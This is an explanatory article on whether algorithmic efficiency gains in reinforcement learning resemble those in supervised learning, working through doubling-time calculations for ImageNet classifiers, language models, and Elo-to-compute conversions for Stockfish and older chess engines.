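# Whether algorithmic progress in reinforcement learning resembles progress in supervised learning

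## What algorithmic progress means in games, vision and language

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a reduction, through better methods, in the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, a new network design might match last year's accuracy with half the computation. Gains from faster chips or larger budgets don't count. Researchers usually express the pace as a doubling time, the time it takes efficiency to double, which halves the resources needed for the same result. The figure matters mostly to people who forecast AI. They have fairly good records of chip speeds and spending, but they have to infer improvements in methods from the systems that used them.

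*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) lists doubling times of 25 days for the video game Dota 2, four months for the board game Go and 16 months for image classification. The image classification figure is almost twenty times the Dota figure, but Hernandez and Brown warn in a note under the table against concluding that methods for Dota improved that much faster. The game figures cover short periods and mostly the work of one research group, so they belong to "a different regime". All three figures are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but the systems get their data in different ways, "the same performance" means something different for each, and far more people had worked on images, for far longer.

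### Learning from targets and learning from rewards

Supervised learning trains a program on a fixed dataset with a target for each example. Given a photograph with the label "leopard", the program assigns a probability to each possible label. The training procedure then adjusts the program's parameters slightly to raise the probability of "leopard", which reduces the loss, a measure of error. It does this for a million or so photographs, usually several times over. The program's predictions don't affect which photograph comes next.

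In reinforcement learning, an agent produces its own data by acting in an environment instead of learning from a fixed dataset. After each action, the environment passes into a new state and returns a reward, and the agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) illustrates these terms with tic-tac-toe. The state is the board, an action is a mark in an empty square, and the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or an unfinished game. An agent that loses isn't told which move was bad, so it has to play many games and compare how they end. The quality of its data is limited by how well it currently plays. Algorithms can therefore improve in ways that hardly exist in image classification, such as exploring more cleverly or reusing old experience.

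Gerald Tesauro's backgammon programs are a rare case of one researcher trying both supervised and reinforcement learning on the same game. Around 1990 he built Neurogammon, which learned from positions that an expert had evaluated and reached an intermediate level. His next program, TD-Gammon, started from random play and learned by self-play, making the moves for both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. Plaat reports that TD-Gammon played about as well as Neurogammon with only the raw board as input, and that adding a simple look-ahead search raised it to world class.

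Inside the training loop the two kinds of learning are closer than these examples suggest. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure. For each position a neural network outputs a set of move probabilities **p** and a predicted result *v*. A search through possible continuations, which the network guides, gives a better set of move probabilities π. The finished game then gives the true result *z*, which is −1, 0 or 1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

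$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term of AlphaZero's loss penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second pulls the network's move choices towards those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. An image classifier minimises a very similar loss. AlphaZero counts as a reinforcement learner because its own search and games supply the targets, which change as it gets stronger. A better network design could help both kinds of system, while a better way of generating games would mostly help AlphaZero.

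### The systems behind the figures

The image figures come from ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Hernandez and Brown asked how much computation later classifiers needed to match AlexNet, which set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet put the correct label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time.

Language models learn from text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. This is also supervised learning, but the text itself provides the targets, so nobody has to write labels. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 by their loss on Wikipedia articles and an older collection, the Penn Treebank.

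Atari agents play old console games from the screen's pixels, with the game's points as the reward. The standard benchmark has 57 games, and most comparisons start from DQN, an agent DeepMind published in 2015. Papers usually report a human-normalised score, where random play is 0% and a human reference score is 100%.

The Go figure compares two DeepMind programs from 2017, AlphaGo Zero and its more general successor, AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play without human games, unlike the earlier AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The Dota figure is for OpenAI Five, which learned by self-play to control a team of five characters.

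Classical chess engines do not use reinforcement learning. They have two hand-designed parts, an evaluation function and a search. The evaluation function scores a position by weighting features that experts chose, such as material, king safety and pawn structure. The search looks ahead through possible moves and uses the scores of the positions it reaches to evaluate the current one, assuming that each side picks its best reply. Alpha-beta pruning shortens the search by skipping lines that cannot change the result. Deep Blue had this design when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as did Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, when AlphaZero played it in 2017.

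Stockfish has since become harder to classify. In August 2020, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the project added a small neural network trained by supervised learning on evaluations of millions of positions. In test matches, the new version was about 90 points stronger in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the expected result. In 2024 the team dropped the handcrafted evaluation altogether. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero that learned by self-play. The current program therefore combines a hand-designed search with a supervised network whose training targets come from a reinforcement learner.

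Chess engines stay in the debate largely because their records are so good. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran, but only one average doubling time each for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The chess result is evidence about game software, since most of the years it covers predate any neural network in the engine. A reader could easily mistake it for evidence about reinforcement learning, because the paper analyses all three fields together to estimate how research effort turns into efficiency.

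### What can become cheaper

Five resources come up in this literature: training compute, samples, search compute, money and wall-clock time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a system. Samples are the examples or environment steps it learns from, and sample efficiency is one divided by the number of samples needed to reach a given performance. Search compute is what a game program uses to choose moves during play. A method can save one of these resources while using more of another.

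On Atari games, training time and the number of frames used can give opposite pictures of progress. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which took 9.5 days. Four years later, DeepMind's MuZero used 20 billion frames but finished in 12 hours because it ran on tens of specialised chips. This is a large improvement in training time but a hundredfold deterioration in the number of frames used, and neither comparison holds the score constant. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) did hold it constant, and found that the number of frames needed to match DQN's score had fallen substantially over the same period.

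In chess, more computation during training can reduce the search needed during play. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, yet it won 28 of their 100 games and lost none. Positions are a poor proxy for computation here, since AlphaZero had to run a deep network on each one. Its training also took a lot of computation, with 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips generating the training games. Other progress in chess reduced only the computation used for search. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on custom hardware. By 2006, Plaat notes, the engine Deep Fritz could face the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining 8 million a second on a computer with one dual-core processor. Plaat credits its fast heuristics and its deeper search of promising lines.

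Training costs can fall for reasons other than better algorithms. In DawnBench, a competition for cheap and fast training, the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell within about a year from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Dorner points out that the factor is only 88 when measured from another early entry, which cost $1,113. The drop reflects better methods, but also cheaper chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of the hardware. A different entry cut training time by a factor of 808 and cost by a factor of about nine.

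Of the five measures, training compute best isolates improvements in method, which is why Hernandez and Brown chose it. But they counted only each model's final training run. This leaves out the large amount of compute used earlier by the automated searches that designed some of the most efficient image classifiers.

### Effective compute

Researchers measure the combined effect of better methods and bigger computers as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, a 10²³ FLOP run with it matches a 10²⁴ FLOP run with the old one. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest experiments of 2018 had 7.5 million times the effective training compute of those in 2012, with a factor of 300,000 from larger runs and a factor of 25 from better methods.

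Ho and colleagues calculate the same quantity, effective compute, from a model's parameters and its training data. Training a language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* operations. If better methods make each parameter and each token twice as useful, effective compute quadruples with no additional hardware.

The multiplication is valid only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. A 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that some improvements are worth much more in large training runs than in small ones. The author, who was giving a personal view and not the group's, also suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a slightly misleading name. The usual measurements cannot separate the effects of better networks and better data, so the term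 covers both.

In reinforcement learning, an agent can often learn from fewer samples by using more compute, for instance by making more training passes over the same experience. If a new method needs half the frames but makes twice as many passes over each, its sample efficiency doubles while its training compute hardly changes. Erdil and colleagues list a doubling time of 11 months for reinforcement learning next to 9 months for computer vision, but the two are not directly comparable because the first is based on frames and the second, from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), is based on training compute.

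### Rates, causes and forecasts

The question of whether progress in reinforcement learning resembles progress in supervised learning has three parts: whether the rates are similar, whether the causes are similar, and whether progress in one field can be used to forecast progress in the other.

A comparison of rates needs the same resource on both sides, a stated level of performance, and periods of similar length. The table with Dota and ImageNet meets only some of these conditions.

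Similar rates of progress could still have unrelated causes. Hernandez and Brown traced the gains in image classification to changes in network design, such as normalisation and sparser connections, and considered most of these changes fairly independent of the task. Some recent gains in chess look more task-specific. Stockfish 18, for example, adjusts its evaluations during play according to patterns that appear in the search, a technique with no obvious use in image classification.

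Whether progress in reinforcement learning resembles progress in supervised learning matters for forecasting, and people already draw conclusions about one from the other. Hernandez and Brown cited the quick gains in Go and Dota as one reason to think that the factor of 25 understated progress in the largest AI systems. Direct estimates for such systems are still very uncertain. The Epoch AI post gives its author's personal best guess as a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from roughly twofold to fiftyfold. Evidence from games could narrow that range if progress in the two fields tends to speed up and slow down together, which might happen even without shared techniques because both fields respond to money and researchers. Even if the fields do share techniques, a forecast would be unreliable if it took its rate from the first two months of work on a new game.

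## How to compute a doubling time at a fixed performance level

Researchers compute a doubling time in four steps. They choose a performance threshold, such as a set accuracy, and find out how much of some resource each method needs to reach it. They then keep only the methods that needed less than every earlier one, which together make up the efficiency frontier, and fit an exponential curve to those records over time. If the first method on the frontier needs an amount $R_0$ and the last one, $t$ months later, needs $R_1$, the doubling time is

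$$T = \frac{t}{\log_2(R_0/R_1)}$$

The ratio $R_0/R_1$ is the efficiency factor, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings. If a method needs an eighth as much compute as one from 24 months earlier, efficiency has doubled three times, or once every 8 months.

Many recent papers give a yearly factor instead. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of that factor. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes estimates of 3 to 60 for the yearly factor, which correspond to doubling times of about 7.6 to 2 months.

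The formula works for any resource, but the meaning of the doubling time can depend on which one is used. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the benchmark score of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for about $73. The original cost about $43,000, according to figures reproduced in Willison (2026). A 600-fold drop in seven years gives a doubling time of about 9 months, though part of that drop came from better chips. In other cases the choice of resource hardly matters. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a public race to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed target. Nearly all the time saved between 2024 and 2026 came from using fewer operations. Other improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1, although the race began with software that was already very fast.

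### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown used the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of an AlexNet they trained themselves as their threshold. For most of the later classifiers, they trained open-source implementations with close to the standard settings and noted how many epochs (full passes through the 1.28 million training images) each needed to match that score. Training compute is the number of operations per image times the number of images times the number of epochs. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it, because training also computes the parameter adjustments, which takes about twice as many operations as classification.

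AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations to classify an image and trained for 90 epochs. Training it therefore took 3 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, uses 0.39 billion operations per image and matched AlexNet after four epochs, for a total of 6.0 × 10¹⁵. The efficiency factor is 44.

The table lists the six models on the frontier. Their dates and compute figures come from OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did the study. A teraflop/s-day is the number of operations performed in a day at a trillion operations per second.

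| Model | Date | Compute (teraflop/s-days) | Efficiency factor | Factor from fewer epochs | Factor from cheaper epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
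| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily on this frontier. ResNet-50, from 2015, reaches 92.9% accuracy when fully trained, but it needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach 79.1%.

AlexNet and EfficientNet are 84 months apart, and log₂ 44 is about 5.46, so the formula gives a doubling time of 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. A least-squares line through the logarithms of all six points gives 15.8, which may explain the difference.

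The pace varied much more from one record to the next. From GoogLeNet to MobileNet, compute fell by a factor of about 2.5 in 31 months, a doubling time of 23 months. ShuffleNet then nearly halved the compute in 11 weeks. MobileNet and ShuffleNet alone would give a doubling time of under three months.

The last two columns show how each network reduced training compute. GoogLeNet learned in far fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each epoch took about 2.6 times as much compute. ShuffleNet used 5.5 times less compute per epoch than AlexNet, but it needed 24 epochs, compared with 8 for GoogLeNet. EfficientNet's gain came mostly from needing fewer epochs. This matters for the comparison with reinforcement learning, where many studies count environment steps. The nearest equivalent for ImageNet is the number of images processed, including repeats. By that count, the gain is 22-fold, the doubling time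 is about 19 months, and ShuffleNet isn't on the frontier.

### How small choices move the answer

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained 0.3 of a percentage point over the other 28. If its training had stopped at 62 epochs, the threshold would have been almost the same, but Hernandez and Brown calculate that the efficiency factor would have been 30 instead of 44. The doubling time would then be about 17 months.

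The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, had a bigger effect. The usual schedule cuts it tenfold after 30 epochs, and many models reached AlexNet's performance right after that cut, at epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, while final accuracy hardly changed. If the last model on the frontier had needed twice as much compute, the measured efficiency gain would be 22-fold and the doubling time 18.8 months. With four times as much compute, the doubling time would be 24 months.

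Other choices probably made the factor of 44 too low. Designers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, so most of the newer models didn't reach AlexNet's accuracy as efficiently as they could have. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to that accuracy, it became 2.1 times as efficient. They also believe their AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original did.

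Errors like these distort the doubling time more when the total gain is small. Halving a 44-fold gain removes one of about 5.5 doublings, which lengthens the doubling time by roughly a fifth. Halving a 5-fold gain, like the one behind the Dota figure, removes one of only 2.3 doublings and lengthens the doubling time by three quarters.

Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder threshold, ResNet-50's 92.9%, and were surprised to get nearly the same doubling time, 17 months. This is weak evidence that the threshold matters little, since it compares only two models, and the rounded figures in their table (a factor of 10 in four years) give 14.4 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, tested five thresholds and found a much larger effect. It used top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess and on which AlexNet scores about 63%. The time for compute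 requirements to halve was 7.7 months at a threshold of 60%, 6.7 months at 80% and 0.67 months at 88%. Older designs can reach an easy threshold with a bit more compute, which makes algorithms look less important. Reaching a hard threshold with those designs might take almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms.

### Frontier lines and statistical fits

Drawing a line through frontier points requires few assumptions about how compute affects performance, because every point is at about the same performance level. It does assume steady exponential improvement and accurate compute figures. Underestimates are especially a problem because the frontier consists of the lowest compute values, so a model with underestimated compute ends up on it. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, found that a couple of wrong database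 entries had raised an early version of the estimate to about 200× per year.

Scher drew a separate line for each of a dozen score levels on an index of language-model benchmarks. At one level, six frontier models released within seven months gave a rate of about 30,000 times a year. At the next level up, two models released five weeks apart gave 2.1 times a year. A third line had three points, and its rate ranged from 1.15 to ten million times a year depending on which model Scher left out. The overall estimate depends heavily on how one averages the lines. The median is 16 times a year, and Scher's weighted mean is about 60.

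*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of a short window. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. The formula gives a doubling time of 13 days, or a yearly gain by a factor of 5¹² (about 240 million). The two models came from different companies, whose methods may have differed long before either release.

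The alternative to a frontier line is to fit a statistical model to all the systems, whatever their performance, with an equation that relates performance to compute and date. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, accuracy depends partly on a term for the logarithm of effective compute:

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{compute})$$

A similar term covers data. Doubling the compute raises $C$ by $\alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln 2$, and a year of better methods raises it by $\alpha_{\text{year}}$. Better methods therefore do the work of one doubling in

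$$T = \ln 2 \times \frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}} \text{ years}$$

Their estimates of the two coefficients, 0.154 and 0.159, give a doubling time of about 8 months. When they refitted the equation many times on resampled data, the doubling time averaged 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu think their doubling time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy threshold, and partly because their method also captures faster software libraries. The second reason seems weaker, because they estimated compute from each model's architecture, dataset size and number of epochs, and that estimate doesn't fall when a library runs faster. The two studies also used different evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded retrained copies of older models and designs found by automated search, which rules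 out most of Hernandez and Brown's training runs as well as EfficientNet.

A statistical fit can use many more models than a frontier line, but it needs more assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models, most of them recent, to estimate each year separately. They warn against concluding that the rate was in fact constant. The fit also counts as algorithmic progress any improvement over time that compute and data don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain and that economists attribute to productivity. The paper also argues that the usual equation is wrong because it assumes the same gain at every scale.

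Newer models nearly always use more compute, so the effect of compute is hard to separate from that of date. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried several methods on one collection of language-model results. A simple regression on compute and date gave a gain of about 20-fold per year. Their preferred method first measured the effect of compute within families of models that shared the same algorithms and data, and gave about 6-fold per year. But it relied on 12 models from three families, and the separate estimates for those families were 4, 5 and 20. Fitting frontier lines to the same collection gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10.

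Differences in algorithm quality between laboratories can also bias a fit. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the usual equation assumes all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let laboratories use less data, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

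Whitfill's rough calculation suggests that Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for language models could be about nine times too high. Their fit gave an exponent of about 0.04 for the effect of data on loss, while controlled experiments had found about 0.37. Ho and colleagues attribute this gap to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill accepts that it could have many causes besides selection bias.

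Neither method is clearly better. A frontier line is easier to check because a reader can look up the few models that determine it. It works reasonably well for a large gain over many years, such as from AlexNet to EfficientNet, but it is close to useless with only a few months of data. A statistical fit depends less on any one model, but its confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

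### The first system to reach a threshold

Both ways of estimating a rate have trouble measuring the progress that first makes a capability possible. No classifier before AlexNet had reached its accuracy, so there is no earlier compute figure to put into the formula, and the factor of 44 leaves out the progress that led to AlexNet. OpenAI suggests that breakthroughs behind a new capability may have reduced the compute it requires "from totally infeasible to merely high". Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, the Atari agent, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They therefore think the factor of 44 may greatly understate progress in image classification.

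Researchers can try to estimate how much compute an old design would need to reach the threshold by training it at several sizes and extending the curve. This assumes the curve holds far beyond the sizes anyone has tested. The old design's performance might also level off below the threshold, in which case no amount of compute would be enough.

Scher therefore distinguishes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier system reached, from progress at the frontier of what AI can do. Catch-up may be faster, since later developers know it can be done and can often train on the first system's output. The ImageNet figure measures catch-up with AlexNet, and the Go figure measures catch-up with AlphaGo Zero, so the Go figure leaves out the work that first brought a program to that level.

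## How to turn Elo gains into compute multipliers

Doubling times are measured at a fixed level of performance, but chess records usually compare programs with the same resources. When Stockfish's developers release a new version, for example, they report how many Elo points it gained at equal thinking time. To turn those points into a compute multiplier, we also need to measure how many points the older version would gain from more thinking time.

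### The Elo formula and the exchange rate

If player A's rating is Δ points above player B's, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The expected score depends only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

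Nothing in the formula refers to compute. A gain of 100 points might be worth 50% more thinking time to one program and ten times as much to another. To find the exchange rate, testers play a program against a copy of itself that has more time. If each doubling of compute adds $b$ points, a gain of Δ points is worth a compute multiplier of

$$M = 2^{\Delta/b}$$

For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues convert an Elo gain Δ into a compute multiplier with $M = \exp(\Delta/142.987)$, so a doubling of compute corresponds to 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 Elo. The constant probably comes from *Useful data*, a page of test results in Stockfish's documentation, which gives a gain of 1.43 Elo for each 1% speedup. A 1% speedup raises the natural logarithm of compute by about 0.01, and 1.43 divided by 0.01 is 143. But the page limits this rule to speedups of less than about 5%, while Erdil and colleagues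 apply their formula to eleven years of progress.

A common rule of thumb in computer chess is 70 Elo per doubling of compute. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) describes that number as "forum wisdom" that may not be the last word. The assumed Elo per doubling matters a lot because it is in the exponent of the compute multiplier. At 99 Elo per doubling, a gain of 400 points is about four doublings, or a multiplier of 16. At 70, it is 5.7 doublings, or a multiplier of 52. For a gain of 800 points, the multipliers are about 270 and 2,800.

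### Stockfish's measured rate

Erdil and colleagues found that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024. If that rate compounds annually, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.55 each year and doubled every 19 months. If it compounds continuously, the yearly factor is $e^{0.55}$, or 1.73, and the doubling time is 15 months.

The continuous reading is more likely. Erdil and colleagues define the growth of research inputs with logarithms, as is usual for continuous rates, and independent test results also support this reading. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that in the Stockfish team's own tests, version 13 was 631 Elo stronger than version 3, which was about eight years older. Dividing 631 by 142.987 and then by eight gives a continuous rate of 0.55 a year. Growth of 55% a year, compounded annually, would have produced only about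 500 points.

The 15-month doubling time depends on how many Elo points count as one doubling of compute. At 70 Elo per doubling, the same 631 points would equal nine doublings in eight years, or one every 11 months.

Progress was also uneven. The neural evaluation added in 2020 gained roughly 90 points, which the formula converts into a factor of 1.9, more than a year of average progress in one step. More recently, Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 each gained at most 46 points over the previous version, a factor of about 1.4.

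### Why the exchange rate changes

The Elo gain from doubling a program's thinking time varies between programs, and for a single program it varies with speed. Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, tested this in *time odds matches* (2021) by playing eleven engines against copies of themselves with twice as much time, starting from an average of one second per move. The table gives the Elo gain from each doubling for four of the engines.

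| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Most engines gained less Elo from each further doubling of compute, and the strongest engines gained least. A strong engine with plenty of time probably finds most of the good moves already, so a longer search rarely changes its choice. The less an engine gains per doubling, the larger the compute multiplier for a given Elo gain. A 400-point gain corresponds to a multiplier of 10 at Fruit's rate of 121 Elo per doubling, and about 1,500 at Stockfish 14's rate of 38.

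Draws account for part of this. When Stockfish 14 played a copy of itself that had twice the time, 84% of the games were draws. The copy won about five games for every one it lost, but it scored only 55.4%, which equals a gain of 38 Elo. To get fewer draws, Stockfish's developers run many of their tests from openings that favour one side. In one-minute games between the same two engines, version 17 was 164 points ahead of version 14 from such openings, but only 72 ahead from ordinary ones.

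Testing a program against its own earlier versions also inflates rating gains. Stockfish 13 is 631 points above Stockfish 3 in such tests, but only 379 points above it on the CCRL list, which rates many different engines against each other. The formula converts 631 points into a multiplier of 82 and 379 points into 14. The inflation matters less when the exchange rate comes from the same kind of match as the gain, because it then raises both the rate and the gain.

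The Elo gained from extra speed also depends on the length of the games. *Useful data* gives 2.10 Elo for each 1% of extra speed in ten-second games and 1.43 in one-minute games, or about 146 and 99 Elo per doubling. Even 99 looks too high for larger changes. In a 1,000-game match, a copy of Stockfish with eight minutes beat one with a single minute by 218 Elo, or about 73 per doubling. At 99 Elo per doubling, those 218 points would convert to a multiplier of 4.6, when the true ratio was 8.

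Testers can avoid the conversion by giving the older program more time until the match is even. The developers did this with Stockfish 14 and 17. In ten-second games, version 14 needed about six times as much time. In one-minute games, eight times as much was not quite enough, and the developers extrapolated to a factor of 16. The formula would have given a factor of only 3.2 for the 164-point gap. The two releases are a little over three years apart, so a factor of six means a doubling time of about 15 months, and a factor of 16 means less than ten months. In the Stockfish 17 release announcement, the developers use the lower figure, describing analysis as at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

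### Hippke's experiments

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still let a modern engine play as well as Garry Kasparov did in 1997. He ran 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, played slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older engines. He varied how many positions Stockfish 8 could search, kept its memory constant, and converted the search speeds into the speeds of old processors. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 desktop processor, on sale in 1994, could run 70 million. Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

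Hippke redid the calculation in 2021, measuring speed in chess positions per second instead of instructions, and moved the date to 1997. His measurements also allow an earlier date. Stockfish 8 needed about 80,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2850, which is fewer than 4,000 per second at his 22.5 seconds per move, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search 6,200 per second. He warns that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few for computers that old. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the first program rated above every human to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had 2902 and Kasparov 2851. A ten-year lead for the newer algorithm is therefore about right, but the exact year is uncertain.

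The 2021 study also measured how much Elo Stockfish 8 lost each time its compute was halved, starting from 17.5 million positions per move. It lost 14 points at the first halving and 335 at the twelfth. The losses clearly grew as compute fell, but the 14-point figure comes from only 100 games. Even if 80 of those games were draws, the 95% margin of error would be about 30 points either way, so the true loss could have been zero or more than 40. At 14 points per doubling, a 400-point gain would convert to a compute multiplier of about 400 million. Hippke later raised the number of games to 1,000, and the losses still varied widely, from 53 points at one step to 175 at the next.

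Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is more useful, because it measures the multiplier directly. He gave version 3 more time until the two versions played evenly, which took 32 times as much compute, with a range of 30 to 35. That is five doublings in eight years, or one about every 19 months, which is somewhat slower than Erdil and colleagues' rate. But all the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the later tests of versions 14 and 17 suggest that longer games could have given a larger multiplier.

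Hippke also estimated how much of the progress came from hardware. A good desktop processor in 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013, and an eightfold increase, or three doublings, closed 189 points of the gap between the versions. That is half of the 379 points on the CCRL list, or 30% of the 631 points in self-tests. The CCRL figure seems more believable, because if the first three doublings closed 189 points, the remaining two would have had to close 442 to reach 631.

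To cover a longer span, Hippke used Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. It lost all of its first 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so he could not estimate the gap between them. He then played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 at equal thinking time. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, a deficit of 941 ± 63 Elo. Since Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 at that speed, Hippke put Rebel at 2689 on modern hardware, compared with 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. By this estimate, about 200 times as much compute added 274 points.

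That is only 36 points per doubling, which is hard to reconcile with Schröder's results. His later program ProDeo 3.1, a descendant of Rebel, gained between 88 and 127 points from each doubling he tried. The most likely explanation is that the 2415 and 3630 ratings come from different lists, decades apart and with different opponents. Hippke's conclusion that algorithms produced 77% of the progress since Rebel depends on the same subtraction.

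### Which engine gets the other's computer

Hippke ran the matches with older engines because Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had offered prizes of up to $10,000 for such experiments. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that the multiplier depends on which program sets the standard. He proposed two matches between engines from very different years:

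- The old engine plays on the hardware of its time, and testers find out how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
- The new engine plays on the hardware of its time, and testers find out how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware, a multiplier of 100, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware. Both numbers could be correct, because developers design engines for the computers they have. A modern engine may rely on large memory tables or many processor cores that an older program can't use, so a comparison on new hardware combines improvement with adaptation to bigger machines. A comparison on old hardware removes most of that advantage and comes closer to measuring improvement at the original task. It may still understate how fast software can improve, since hardly anyone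 now works on chess for slow computers.

On a graph of Elo against the logarithm of compute, each program has its own curve. The vertical distance between two curves is the Elo gain at equal compute, and the horizontal distance at a chosen rating gives the compute multiplier. The multiplier is the same at every rating only if one curve is a copy of the other shifted horizontally.

Hippke's results for engines far apart in time fit Christiano's argument. From Hippke's graphs, Christiano concluded that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 computer world championship with about 50 times less compute than the actual winner, Fritz. Over 21 years, that is a doubling time of nearly four years. He gave no number for how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match modern engines, because they basically could not scale up to that level. Someone could therefore defend either a rate of software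 progress three times slower than Stockfish's 15-month doubling time or one with no upper limit.

The two directions may agree over shorter periods. Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13, and that Stockfish 13 played evenly with Stockfish 3 when slowed by a factor of about 30. He played only ten games at the slowed setting, so this is weak evidence.

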